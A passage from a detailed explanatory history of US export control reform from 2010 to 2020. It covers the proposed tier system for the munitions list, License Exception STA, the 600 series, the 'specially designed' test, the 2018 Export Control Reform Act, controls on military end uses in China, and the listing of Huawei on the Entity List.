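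The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2010) turned the results into a proposed rule on December 10, with a tier marked beside the entries. The old list had covered "Military tanks, combat vehicles, half-tracks and gun carriers," as WTTL's *Administration Rolls Out Export Control Initiatives* (2010), a report in a trade newsletter, pointed out. The new one was far more detailed. Some of its entries, in shortened form, were:

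| Item | Tier |
|---|---|
| Vehicles specially designed to deploy weapons of mass destruction | 1 |
| Armor still in development | 1 |
| Tanks built after 1955 with a gun of 120 mm or more, an autoloader, a hybrid electric drive or certain other features | 2 |
| Other tanks built after 1955 | 3 |
| Self-launching bridges rated above class 60 | 2 |
| Self-launching bridges rated class 60 or below | 3 |
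| Torsion bars (suspension springs) for Tier 2 tanks of more than 50 tons | 2 |
| Technology for designing or making those torsion bars | 1 |
| Operation manuals | 3 |

The M1A1, the US Army's main tank, carries a 120 mm gun and so would have been in Tier 2. That fits the criteria, since allies such as Germany build comparable tanks. The know-how to make a product was often in a higher tier than the product itself, presumably because a buyer who learns how to make torsion bars, for example, can keep making them. For the same reason, allowing a foreign company to manufacture a Tier 2 vehicle was a Tier 1 transaction.

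The entries for transparent armor show how officials turned a judgment of military value into numbers. They used a ratio called *Em*, which compares an armor's stopping power with that of the same weight of standard armor steel. Crystalline transparent armor with an *Em* of 1.3 or more went into Tier 2. If it scored lower but still met a set standard of ballistic protection, its tier depended on its weight, because lighter armor with the same protection is worth more to an army. Armor of up to 30 pounds per square foot went into Tier 2, and armor of between 30 and 40 pounds into Tier 3.

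The proposed rule included Tier 1 entries even though the August analysis had found no Tier 1 items. The analysis may have found none because it counted items that companies had received licenses to export, and few companies apply to export nuclear delivery vehicles. Officials may also have changed their minds about some of the technology.

The proposal did not fully follow the State Department's own guidelines. The department had told commenters to avoid the phrase "predominately used," but the draft definition of "specially designed," a term that appears throughout the proposal, depended on whether an item was used "exclusively or predominantly" with a weapon. Many entries relied on other categories, which was a more practical problem. For example, a tank was also in Tier 2 if it carried a Tier 2 weapon, fire-control system or jammer, but much of that equipment fell under other categories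 of the munitions list, where officials had not yet assigned tiers.

### One item at two dates

To see how an item was meant to move between tiers, suppose that in 2011 an American company makes a signal processor that nobody else can match. It is the kind of component Gates had mentioned, used in mobile phones but also important in radars that can detect stealth aircraft.

Officials first assess the processor's military value. US air power depends on stealth, and they conclude that a rival with such radars would pose a grave threat, so the advantage is critical and *v* is 1. The only supplier is American, so *a* is also 1. The processor goes into Tier 1, and the supplier needs a license to sell it to a phone company in Britain.

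By 2016 companies in Japan, Germany and the Netherlands sell comparable processors, and their governments control exports of them. The American company sends BIS the competitors' catalogs and a comparison of the processors' specifications with the CCL entry. Officials accept the evidence and raise *a* to 2. They still consider the advantage critical, but the larger number determines the tier, so the processor drops to Tier 2. The company can probably ship it to Britain without a license if the customer accepts the limits on re-export, but still needs a license for China.

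A single Japanese competitor might not have been enough to move the processor out of Tier 1, because a Tier 1 item may have a very small number of foreign suppliers with effective controls. Officials could also have moved only part of the entry. BIS had asked how to divide its entries by tier, down to the subparagraph, so a faster version that only the American company could make might have stayed in Tier 1 while the 2011 model moved to a lower tier.

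### Who judges availability

The government kept the final decision on every item. The Bureau of Industry and Security invited companies to report which items on its list were made outside a group of 37 countries, mostly in Europe but also including Japan, South Korea and Argentina. The bureau wanted more than a statement that foreign versions existed, ideally evidence that the item was actually available from a non-US source in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality.

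Companies often know their competitors' products better than officials do, but they also gain if the government concludes that an item is widely available. The Defense Department, which had reason to be cautious, led the interagency teams that applied the criteria. Neither department's notice set a timetable for re-examining an item, provided for an outside check on the result, or committed the government to collecting the kind of data on foreign suppliers that it had lacked in the 1990s.

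BIS left Russia off the list of 37 countries even though it belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, so an item that Russia produced could count as available outside the group. Israel and Taiwan were also missing, so a product that only American and Taiwanese companies made might have counted as widely available unless officials decided that Taiwan's export controls were effective enough.

It is harder to choose the right tier when an item remains just as dangerous but more suppliers begin to sell it. Suppose that in 2019 a Chinese company begins to sell the radar processor to anyone who can pay. Now *a* is 3, and the processor falls to Tier 3 even though officials still regard the advantage as critical. The argument for this result is that US controls achieve little when buyers can get the item elsewhere. But the Chinese version may be scarce or unreliable, in which case American sales would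 still help a hostile buyer. The tests of quantity and quality were meant to account for this, but they depend on facts about foreign factories that are difficult to establish.

The planners exempted some items from the availability argument. An unmanned missile that can carry a nuclear warhead stays in Tier 1 no matter how many countries build one. The planners evidently thought some items were worth withholding even when others would sell them, but they chose those items by type of weapon rather than by how much harm they could do. A conventional item could therefore pose what BIS called a grave threat and still end up in the lowest tier.

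Moving an item to Tier 3 was less risky in practice than it sounds, because Tier 3 items would still need licenses for some destinations and the ban on munitions exports to China would remain. The government could also try to persuade the new suppliers to impose controls. If a partner country agreed, the item could stay in Tier 2, but a Chinese supplier was unlikely to agree.

Removing an item from the control lists was harder than moving it to a lower tier. If a multilateral regime controlled an item that met none of the tests, the State Department would keep it in Tier 3 until the regime changed its list. Most entries on the CCL come from these regimes. Wolf expected Tier 3 items to be "ripe for review" by the regimes, but the United States could not remove them on its own without breaking its commitments.

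### Postponement

The administration had hoped to rewrite the whole munitions list in 2011. Eighteen teams were to do the work, and twelve had started by mid-December 2010, according to WTTL. Foreign partners still expected tiers in the summer of 2011. The Defense MOU Attachés Group, a Washington network of 21 countries with US defense trade agreements, welcomed the move toward "aligned and tiered control lists" in its comments on a July 2011 proposal.

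The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011), a new proposal for Category VII published on December 6, 2011, had no tiers. The department explained that it had postponed them, partly because of comments on the December 2010 notices. It planned to publish the revised categories one at a time, so adopting the tiers immediately would have left some categories with the old numbering and structure while others followed a completely different one, disrupting the systems that exporters used to comply with the rules. The department chose to build positive lists first and return to the structure afterward.

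According to the Congressional Research Service, a related reason for postponing the tiers was reportedly that the administration would have had to assign one to every item on the munitions list before it could publish any revised category. This is plausible because nobody could have applied the entry for Tier 2 tanks in the first Category VII proposal without knowing which guns, sensors and jammers were in Tier 2. The administration also wanted to begin with the categories that most affected how well US and allied forces could work together, and waiting for a complete ranking would have delayed them.

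Without tiers, the rule no longer had to separate a tank with a 120 mm gun from one with a smaller gun, so the new entry read simply "tanks." The proposal was more detailed about parts, naming the components that would stay on the munitions list, such as armored hulls and reactive armor, and sending the rest to Commerce. The two versions differed so much that the State Department did not assess the comments on the first and asked people to resubmit any that still applied.

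The department still described tiers as an ultimate objective of the reform, but the postponement appears to have become permanent. The first revised lists took effect on October 15, 2013, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2013) called the reform's most significant milestone. By January 2020, when the Congressional Research Service updated its account, the government had finished moving items out of fifteen munitions categories but had not revived the tiers. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also used tiers, but to rank countries rather than items.

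## What the reform changed in practice, 2011 to 2017

With the tiers postponed, the administration turned to changes it could make by regulation. In 2011 it created a license exception for exports to allies. From 2013 it moved less sensitive military items from the USML to the CCL, but kept some of the USML's stricter treatment for them. It also sorted countries into new groups to apply these rules, and the chip controls of the 2020s still use those groups.

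### A license exception for allies

License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) lets companies send many controlled items to friendly countries without individual licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed it on December 9, 2010, the same date as its tier criteria, and put it into force on June 16, 2011. Its final rule, *Export Control Reform Initiative* (2011), names two groups of countries.

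The larger group has 36 members: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Turkey and 29 European countries. For these countries, STA covers items that need a license for any of six reasons, including national security, regional stability and the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The smaller group is Albania, Hong Kong, India, Israel, Malta, Singapore, South Africa and Taiwan. For these eight, STA covers only items whose sole reason for needing a license is national security, and BIS wrote exclusions into 49 CCL entries to keep out most items designated as sensitive under the Wassenaar Arrangement.

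The proposal would have opened STA to 37 countries on the broad terms and to another 127 destinations on narrower ones, with nearly all of the 127 limited to civilian uses. BIS cut the 127 to eight and dropped the civilian-use condition, citing only foreign policy reasons for the shorter list.

Some items are ineligible for STA whoever the buyer is, including missile technology, encryption, instruments of torture and the more dangerous pathogens. A laboratory in one of the 36 countries can receive certain toxins, but only 100 milligrams of a toxin per shipment and six shipments a year from any one supplier.

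Suppose an American company wants to send a controlled sensor to a manufacturer in Germany under STA. It has to do three things:

1. Give the German company the sensor's ECCN.
2. Obtain a written statement before shipping. In it the German company acknowledges that the sensor is coming under STA, promises not to send it anywhere the EAR forbid, and agrees to show its records to the US government on request.
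3. Notify the German company in writing, with each shipment, that the goods are traveling under STA.

One statement can cover repeated shipments of the same item, but the exporter must keep a log that matches every shipment to a statement. If the German company later sells the sensor to a Polish one, it can use STA again but must collect the same paperwork from its customer. The German company can't use License Exception APR, which would otherwise let companies in allied countries re-export some goods to places outside the two STA groups. To sell the sensor to China, it would need a US license. These restrictions are the "higher fences" Wolf had described in 2010.

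STA achieved much of what the planners had intended for Tier 2 by easing sales to partners while keeping the license requirement for everyone else. Officials also used their draft tier judgments to decide what to exclude from STA, although BIS noted that nothing could formally belong to a tier yet. In the proposal, BIS listed 29 CCL entries that might contain Tier 1 items, including those for integrated circuits and high-performance computers. Companies responded with evidence that foreign suppliers sold some of these goods, and the final rule did not exclude any of the 29 entries as such. It did exclude some software and technology for jet engines, because officials could not find a satisfactory way to separate Tier 1 from Tier 2 know-how.

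BIS expected STA to replace more than 3,000 licenses a year. Some companies that commented on the proposal thought this was a small share of the low-risk applications BIS was handling. Others saw little use in the exception. One company held about 100 licenses for equipment controlled because of its use in chemical weapons, and sold mostly to Taiwan, Singapore, China and Israel. STA did not help it, while a South Korean competitor could get a license in a week or two.

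Several companies objected to the consignee statement. They reported that foreign customers disliked acknowledging US jurisdiction, and one company asked why BIS needed signed promises from countries it called low risk. BIS replied that the promises kept the goods inside the low-risk group. That answer is reasonable if the main danger is an honest buyer who resells without knowing the rules. A buyer who intends to divert the goods can also sign the form, though the signature and the log would make it easier to prove a case against him.

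### Military items move to Commerce

The second, larger change was the 600 series, a set of Commerce Control List entries for military items that the President had decided no longer needed State Department control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the series in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2013), published on April 16. The first ten entries covered military aircraft, jet engines and related items, and took effect that October. BIS gave exporters 180 days to reclassify their products, although one had asked for four years.

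An entry's number shows where it comes from. In 9A610, the entry for military aircraft, the 9 and the A are the usual CCL category and group, the 6 marks a military item, and the 10 follows the numbering of Wassenaar's munitions list, which most allies use. Paragraphs .a to .w of an entry list specific items. Paragraph .x covers every other part "specially designed" for the military equipment, and paragraph .y lists parts of so little military importance that they need a license for only a few destinations.

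The table compares the treatment of an item on the two lists. It leaves out the minor parts in paragraph .y.

| | On the USML | In the 600 series |
|---|---|---|
| License requirement | Nearly every destination | Every destination except Canada, unless a license exception applies |
| Foreign product containing the item | Needs US permission if it contains even one such part | Needs US permission only if controlled US content exceeds 25 percent, but at any level if it is going to a country under a US arms embargo |
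| Sale to a country under a US arms embargo | General policy of denial | General policy of denial |

The middle row matters most to foreign manufacturers. Suppose a French company builds a military helicopter worth $10 million, with $2 million of American 600 series parts and nothing from the USML. The American share is 20 percent, which is below the threshold for Brazil, so the company can sell the helicopter there without US permission. Before the reform, a single American USML part would have been enough to require permission, even for a sale from one NATO country to another. If the buyer is China, the threshold is zero and the company needs a US license, which it will almost certainly not get.

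BIS first proposed a 10 percent threshold for 600 series content for all countries. Fourteen commenters complained that they would have to run two calculations on the same product, so BIS adopted 25 percent for most countries and kept zero for the embargoed ones. Four commenters still objected to the zero threshold, arguing that manufacturers choose suppliers while designing a product and will avoid American parts if those parts could cause a problem with any possible customer. BIS answered that the old threshold had been zero for every country, so the change could only weaken the incentive to avoid American parts.

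The Congressional Research Service notes that a foreign company can use STA for most 600 series parts, but the conditions are much tighter than for dual-use goods. Only the 36 countries qualify, and the item must ultimately serve the US government, someone in the United States, or the armed forces, police or a similar agency of one of those countries. Every foreign company in the chain must already have appeared on an approved US license, and private recipients have to accept inspections. Complete aircraft need advance approval. Exporters pointed out that they had no access to the government's licensing records, so they couldn't tell which customers had appeared on a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the law barred it from publishing the names, but exporters could ask their customers.

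The move could also have increased double licensing. A company shipping a fighter with its spare parts had previously needed one State Department license. With the spares on the CCL, it might have needed a second license from Commerce. President Obama therefore signed an executive order in March 2013 that allowed the State Department to license Commerce-controlled items shipped with, and for use with, items on the munitions list.

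### One aircraft part, two steps

Paragraph .x depends on the meaning of "specially designed," which exporters had never agreed on. Some treated any part modified slightly for a military customer as controlled, while others reasoned that a part that performed like a civilian one was not controlled, whatever its shape. Two companies cited the minutes of a 1975 COCOM meeting to support their reading. In 2013 the Commerce and State Departments adopted similar two-step definitions, an approach BIS called "catch and release."

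For example, a manufacturer makes a hydraulic pump for a military transport plane that the reform has moved to entry 9A610. The manufacturer finds that neither the munitions list nor the named paragraphs of 9A610 mention the pump, so only paragraph .x can apply.

The first step catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance described in the control list, or if it is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a listed item. The pump is a component for the plane, which is a listed item, so this step catches the pump.

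In the second step the manufacturer checks six grounds for release, any one of which is enough.

1. *The government has already decided that the part does not belong under such a control.* Nobody has asked about this pump.
2. *The part is a fastener or other simple hardware, such as a washer, spring or wire.* The pump is not, but the bolts that hold it in place are, even if the manufacturer shaped them for this one aircraft.
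3. *The part matches one used in an uncontrolled or very lightly controlled product that is or has been in production.* It must have the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit. The manufacturer makes a similar pump for airliners, but the military version works at a higher pressure, so it fails this test.
4. *The developer knew the part would go into both controlled products and uncontrolled or very lightly controlled ones.* The manufacturer designed this pump only for the military plane.
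5. *The developer made a general-purpose part, with no particular product in mind.* That was not the case here.
6. *The developer made the part only for uncontrolled or very lightly controlled products.* That was not the case either.

No release applies, so the pump falls under 9A610.x. The manufacturer needs a license or a license exception to send it anywhere but Canada.

If the manufacturer had planned from the start to sell the same high-pressure pump for a civilian cargo plane, and had kept documents proving it, the fourth release would apply and the pump would leave the 600 series. Two physically identical pumps can therefore be classified differently because of what the engineers knew when they developed them. This is close to the design-intent test that the reformers had wanted to replace with objective measures.

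In a July 2012 speech, Wolf called the concept of "specially designed" items "inherently difficult to apply in reality" and acknowledged that it did not fit the aim of a fully positive list. BIS had asked the public that summer whether it could name every specially designed component instead. It received four comments, two of which stressed how hard that would be. BIS considered it impossible to list every part ever designed for every military item in the world, and it did not want to remove controls by accident. It also conceded that the new definition might increase the number of controlled items, because some companies had interpreted the old phrase as covering too few. Anyone unsure about a part can ask BIS to confirm that it is not specially designed, but the Commerce, State and Defense Departments must all agree.

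### The country groups and the rule for foreign-made goods

The April 2013 rule also created three country groups that appear throughout the later chip controls. Two came from STA and the third from US arms embargoes.

| Group | Where BIS took the list from | What it did in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| A:5 | The 36 countries in the 2011 text of STA | Marked the countries eligible for STA on the broad terms |
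| A:6 | The eight countries in the 2011 text of STA | Marked the countries eligible for STA on the narrow terms |
| D:5 | The countries under a US arms embargo in the State Department's regulations, including China | Set the zero threshold, the policy of denial and the ban on most license exceptions for 600 series items |

BIS created the groups to tidy up its country lists. It had planned to leave the lists scattered through the EAR, but commenters complained that the regulations already contained too many nearly identical lists. BIS then moved the lists into columns of an existing table of country groups and stated that the new columns changed no controls.

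Once the columns existed, officials could apply a new restriction to a whole group of countries by citing its label. They could also change a country's treatment under many rules at once by moving it to another column. A 2014 US law required the President to take steps to move Israel from the group of eight to the group of 36, but according to the Congressional Research Service, Israel had apparently not moved by January 2020. India moved from the group of eight to the group of 36 in August 2018. An older column, A:1, still listed the members of COCOM until May 2015, more than twenty years after COCOM dissolved, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) replaced them with members of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

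Country Group D:5 gave officials a category for countries under a US arms embargo that they could use in the dual-use regulations. In 2013 it applied to items that were military by definition. BIS restricted China further by requiring a license to send it any 600 series item, including the minor parts in paragraph .y. One commenter thought this excessive for parts without a military use. BIS replied that parts specially designed for military equipment presumably have a military use.

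The same rule extended the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which applies to goods made abroad with US technology even if they contain no American parts. The existing FDPR covered only foreign goods that were controlled for national security reasons and were going to countries that raised national security concerns or supported terrorism. The goods also had to be the direct product of US technology controlled for national security reasons, or come from a plant that was itself a direct product of such technology.

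In 2013 BIS added a version of the FDPR for military items. Suppose the French helicopter company makes a rotor hub entirely from French parts but follows American drawings that fall under the 600 series. The hub has no American content, so the 25 percent rule does not cover it. The FDPR does if the hub is itself a 600 series item and is going to a country in one of five groups: those of national security concern, those of chemical and biological weapons concern, those of missile concern, those under a US arms embargo, and those that support terrorism. The company then needs the license that an American exporter would need. The same is true if the hub is made by a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is the direct product of American 600 series technology.

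Three commenters objected that BIS had included too many countries. BIS kept those countries because it expected to control certain 600 series items only for missile, chemical or biological reasons. The rule still applied only when both the American technology and the foreign product were military. Later rules against the Chinese company Huawei and on advanced chips used the same method but dropped the military requirement.

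### New technology, chip tools and satellites

A positive list is limited because nobody can describe a product before it exists. BIS addressed this with the holding entries Wolf had promised in 2010. On April 13, 2012, it created the 0Y521 series for items, typically emerging technologies, that appear on no US or multilateral list but should be controlled, either for foreign policy reasons or because they could give a significant military or intelligence advantage.

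An item can stay in the series for one year, during which BIS is supposed to find it a permanent entry. BIS can extend the listing twice, by one year each time, if the United States has asked the relevant multilateral regime to adopt the control. After that, the item can stay only if the head of BIS finds that a further extension serves US security or foreign policy interests. Otherwise it drops to EAR99, the label for goods that are subject to the EAR but do not appear on any list, and most buyers can receive it without a license. The deadlines put into practice two of the seven principles of 2010, that the United States may act alone at first and that it should then persuade its partners or give up the control.

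The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also continued to relax controls when foreign suppliers caught up, including controls on chipmaking equipment. In May 2015, it made plasma etching equipment, which carves circuit patterns into silicon, eligible for an exception covering civilian buyers in countries such as China, after finding that equivalent machines were available there. The same rule adopted a Wassenaar decision on lithography machines, which print those patterns. The control had covered machines able to print features of 95 nanometers or smaller, and the rule lowered that limit to 45 nanometers. BIS explained that the state of the art had advanced. The government had used the same reasoning to set computer thresholds in the 1990s, but abandoned it for chip equipment in 2022.

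Moving commercial communications satellites off the munitions list required an act of Congress, because they were the only category of goods that Congress itself had placed there. President Clinton had transferred control of all of them to the Commerce Department in 1996, but two years later a congressional committee revealed that American manufacturers had improperly passed missile design information to China while analyzing failed launches. Congress returned control to the State Department from March 1999. Manufacturers then complained of delays and lost sales, while foreign competitors designed satellites without American parts and advertised them as "ITAR-free."

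In April 2012 a government review recommended returning the decision to the President, and Congress did so in the defense authorization act for 2013. The Congressional Research Service records that the administration had moved the satellites to the CCL by January 2017. The act bars exporting the satellites and related items it covers to China, North Korea or a state sponsor of terrorism, or launching them there, unless the President finds that the national interest requires it and notifies Congress. The entries for spacecraft also carry the D:5 limits on license exceptions, as a notice on Venezuela in the Federal Register (2019) confirms. The satellites became easier to sell to most of the world but remained off limits to China, much like the 600 series.

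### What became of the four singles

The administration completed none of the four mergers Gates had proposed, but it built partial substitutes for three of them.

| Gates's proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| One control list | Two lists, with a clearer border and many military items moved to the CCL |
| One licensing agency | None; Commerce, State and the Treasury still issue separate licenses |
| One agency to coordinate enforcement | A coordination center in the Department of Homeland Security |
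| One computer system | A database that several departments share, separate websites for exporters, and one combined list of restricted parties |

The proposed single licensing agency got the least attention. The administration made no specific proposal for it after Jones's announcement in June 2010, and Fergusson and colleagues found in June 2021 that licensing was still divided among the three departments.

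The reform made more progress on enforcement. Obama created the Export Enforcement Coordination Center by Executive Order 13558 on November 9, 2010, and it opened in March 2012. Its director comes from Homeland Security and its two deputies from Commerce and Justice. The center is meant to keep investigators from interfering with one another's work and to connect them with the intelligence agencies. It can also screen every license application. Previously, BIS's enforcement office checked applications for dual-use goods, and Homeland Security's investigators checked those submitted to the State Department and the Treasury. In March 2019, GAO found that the center and the intelligence agencies still had not settled their procedures for working together, which limited what the center could do.

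The Commerce and State Departments adopted USXPORTS as their shared computer system. The Pentagon had built this database to track the applications that other departments sent it. Exporters continued to file through separate Commerce and State websites. In February 2016 Brian Nilsson, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the shared database had begun to let agencies see one another's licensing decisions, as Jones had wanted. The combined list of restricted parties, which the administration had started in 2010, grew to more than 24,000 names.

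The departments also found differences they would have to reconcile before any merger, including how they treated foreign companies' employees with ties to two countries. Commerce looked at the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The State Department also considered country of birth, so an engineer born in China who had become a Canadian could need special approval to see technical data his colleagues were using. Employers abroad feared that complying would break their countries' anti-discrimination laws. In 2011 the State Department let approved foreign companies screen such employees for contacts with prohibited countries instead. By 2015 it had stopped using country of birth, but it still considers every citizenship a person has held.

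### Fewer licenses, or the same ones elsewhere

When an item moves to the CCL, an exporter who cannot or will not use STA still has to apply for a license, but to a different department. Commenters on the STA proposal reminded BIS that the State Department had built up a backlog of 10,000 cases in 2007 and asked what would happen when State's items moved to the CCL. BIS replied that it was working on the problem. In its budget request for fiscal year 2017, BIS reported that the reform had increased the burden on both its licensing and its enforcement staff.

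Part of the reform's purpose was to shift work to the Commerce Department, which had the more flexible rules, so a heavier workload at BIS does not mean the reform failed. But it is weak evidence that officials were spending less time on easy cases and more on dangerous ones, as Gates had promised. GAO kept the protection of critical technology on its high-risk list. In 2017 it credited the government with progress but still called for steadier leadership, better coordination and completion of the export control reform. Its 2019 review also found improvement and asked for more.

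## The 2018 law and the turn toward China, 2018 to 2020

Since August 2001 the EAR had depended on a declared emergency that the President renewed each year. Congress ended that arrangement with the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which has no expiration date and became law on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defense authorization act. Lawmakers also had a newer concern that critical technologies were reaching dangerous users, mainly in China, according to the law firm Akin Gump's client alert *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018).

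ECRA changed little for exporters at first. It kept every existing regulation, license and order in force until BIS replaced it, and Akin Gump described the law as essentially codifying the practices BIS had developed since 1979. It gave the Commerce Control List and the Entity List a statutory basis and set the maximum civil fine at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. According to Fergusson and colleagues, the Commerce Department could previously approve a license over other departments' objections at the first stage of an appeal, but ECRA required a majority of the agencies to agree on licenses for certain jet engine technology, commercial satellites and emerging technologies.

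### What the statute says about allies, courts and fees

Congress wrote many of the 2010 initiative's ideas into the act's statement of policy. The text in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021) calls for controls focused on "core technologies" and for a transparent, predictable and timely system, all of which Wolf had asked for in London. Under the policy, the government is also to use controls only after fully considering their effect on the economy.

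The act states that multilateral controls are the most effective and that unilateral controls on widely available items "generally are less effective." The President must seek other governments' cooperation, and the Commerce Department must have a process for assessing whether foreign versions of an item are good enough and plentiful enough to make a US control ineffective. But the act does not require allies' consent for a control. It says that unilateral controls "should be limited" to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests, but this rules out little, as was true of the equivalent principle of 2010.

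An exporter who thinks BIS has ignored these policies has little recourse. ECRA exempts most of BIS's work from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally makes agencies invite comments on a proposed rule and lets courts strike down an unreasonable one. BIS can therefore put a rule into force the day it issues it. Courts can probably still hear some challenges. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that these include constitutional challenges and suits alleging that BIS plainly broke a specific and mandatory prohibition. Dong advocates such lawsuits, but concedes that the plaintiffs in two earlier cases against BIS could not identify such a prohibition.

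Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application for a license or other authorization. The words "in connection with" became important in 2025, when the government began to take a share of chip sales to China. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) found no court decision interpreting the ban.

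### Emerging and foundational technologies

The main new provision was section 1758, which grew out of a companion law on foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. The companion bill's sponsors wanted it to review some American investments abroad too, because a joint venture could give a foreign partner valuable technology that no export control covered. According to Akin Gump, a consensus formed during the hearings that this would burden many harmless ventures and still miss the same technology if a company sold it. Congress instead told the export control agencies to identify such technologies and control them whatever the form of the deal.

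The act doesn't define "emerging" or "foundational." A technology qualifies if it is essential to US national security and existing rules do not already control it. The agencies must draw on public and classified information, CFIUS cases and industry advisers, and must take three things into account:

- how far foreign countries are developing the technology
- what a US control might do to its development in the United States
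- how effective a control would be in limiting its spread to foreign countries

Officials must also give the public a chance to comment, even though BIS is generally exempt from public-comment requirements. Once they identify a technology, BIS must require a license for exports to at least the countries under a US embargo. Arms embargoes count, so China is always covered. The State Department must propose the control to the relevant multilateral regime. If the regime has not adopted it after three years, officials decide whether the United States should keep the control on its own, much as they do with the 0Y521 entries.

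The 2010 tier criteria also covered foreign supply, which determined an item's tier. Under section 1758, officials only have to weigh foreign supply, and they can control a technology that other countries are already developing. BIS could have imposed the same controls without section 1758, as Akin Gump also pointed out, but Congress used the section to instruct it to make the effort.

The effort produced little. In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 broad categories, including artificial intelligence, microprocessors, robotics and quantum technology. Industry groups urged it to keep any controls narrow. By June 2021, according to Fergusson and colleagues, BIS had imposed controls on 24 chemicals, software that automates the analysis of geospatial imagery, and a type of single-use chamber for growing biological agents. It had proposed another control on software for machines that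 assemble DNA. BIS also counted as part of the effort 11 technologies that the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed to control in 2018 and 2019, including a way of finishing wafers for 5-nanometer chips, though five of those decisions came before BIS's own process began. For foundational technologies, BIS had only asked the public for advice.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place* reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, criticized the Commerce Department for not carrying out the law. Some members of Congress complained that the delay was making it harder for CFIUS to screen investments. A short list was partly to be expected, since the criteria favor narrow controls that other countries will share. The control on imagery software was the only finished one that the United States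 had imposed alone. The process had produced no general control on AI or microprocessors, and the Trump administration acted against China mainly through other powers, which didn't require it to ask for comments first.

### Can an exporter identify a civilian buyer?

US rules had long treated civilian and military buyers in China differently. The 1996 computer controls set a higher threshold for civilian buyers, and License Exception Civil End Users (CIV) let them receive many items without a license. By 2020 officials doubted that exporters could tell the two kinds of buyer apart.

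Their reason was military-civil fusion, a Chinese program to apply commercial technology to military ends. A Chinese company with an ordinary civilian business may place an honest order and still pass what it learns to the armed forces through its other contracts. The American seller certifies the buyer as civilian but can't see those contracts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (2020) cites data on exports to CIV customers, the published strategies of the countries concerned, and enforcement cases in which supposedly civilian buyers had diverted American goods to military use. Christopher Ford, who served as assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, went further, describing the program as a challenge for any owner of advanced technology that deals with "any person or entity subject to PRC jurisdiction."

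BIS itself acknowledged that many countries align civilian and defense technology to gain efficiency, innovation and growth. The United States is one of them, and in 1999 the Defense Science Board warned that US forces were coming to rely on commercial technology. A national policy of integration therefore doesn't show that a particular buyer will divert a particular machine, and BIS published no figures on how often CIV customers had done so. If Ford is right about every Chinese company, checking who the buyer is can't distinguish military users from civilian ones, and a control meant for military users applies to all of China. American firms would then lose sales to harmless customers, who could often buy elsewhere.

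On the day it abolished CIV, BIS also proposed to stop companies in partner countries from using License Exception APR to re-export national-security-controlled items to China and other countries of concern. BIS explained that some Wassenaar members saw the threat from military-civil fusion differently and might approve sales that the United States would refuse.

The fusion argument supports government review better than it supports refusal. Officials have intelligence that an exporter lacks, so they may be able to distinguish between buyers when the exporter cannot. The end of CIV fits this reasoning because it added a review without changing the policy for deciding applications. From June 29, 2020, items controlled for national security needed a license for civilian buyers in China, Russia, Venezuela and 20 other countries. The change reversed some of the loosening of the previous decade,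 when BIS had allowed exports of plasma etching machines to civilian buyers under a license exception.

A second rule, which took effect the same day, was harsher. Since 2007 exporters had needed a license to send certain otherwise lightly controlled items to China for a military end use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) widened this requirement in several ways:

- It added military end users in China, a term that includes the armed forces, the national police and intelligence organizations. Listed telecommunications equipment for a police office now needed a license even if its use had nothing to do with weapons.
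- It expanded "military end use" to cover anything that helps someone develop, make, install, run, maintain or repair military items. Any one of these was enough.
- It added 17 classes of items, many of them in electronics and telecommunications.
- It adopted a presumption of denial.

BIS had been receiving only two or three license applications a year under the old rule and thought companies expected to be refused. Such a control mostly affects sales that companies never propose, so the number of licenses is a poor measure of its effect. In December 2020 BIS published a list of 56 Chinese and 45 Russian military end users to help exporters, but warned that buyers not on the list could also be covered.

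The administration also stopped treating Hong Kong as a separate destination after China imposed a national security law there in June 2020. BIS suspended 13 license exceptions that had let companies ship goods to Hong Kong without a license when the same goods would have needed one for the mainland.

### Huawei and the limits of the Entity List

The Huawei case changed the regulations more than any other. Huawei makes telephone network equipment and mobile phones, and the administration was trying to keep its equipment out of 5G networks around the world. On May 16, 2019, BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, citing a federal indictment that accused the company of violating US law, including sanctions on Iran, and of obstructing investigators.

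BIS had started the Entity List in 1997 for buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction and later expanded it to cover anyone who threatened US national security or foreign policy interests. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Once Huawei was on the list, its suppliers needed a license for every item subject to the EAR, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. BIS added another 46 Huawei affiliates in August 2019.

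A temporary license eased the restrictions on Huawei by letting companies maintain its existing networks and send security updates to its phones. When BIS asked in 2020 whether to keep the license, 13 companies and trade associations wanted it to continue, and some said ending it would hurt rural American customers. Twelve individuals or anonymous commenters strongly criticized it. In August 2020 BIS ended the license and kept only a narrow permission for cybersecurity work.

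The Entity List had a larger gap. It restricts only items subject to the EAR, and many of the chips Huawei needed were not. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed chips and paid foreign factories, known as foundries, to make them. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross called this "a very highly technical loophole" that let Huawei use American technology through foreign producers.

### One chip made in Taiwan

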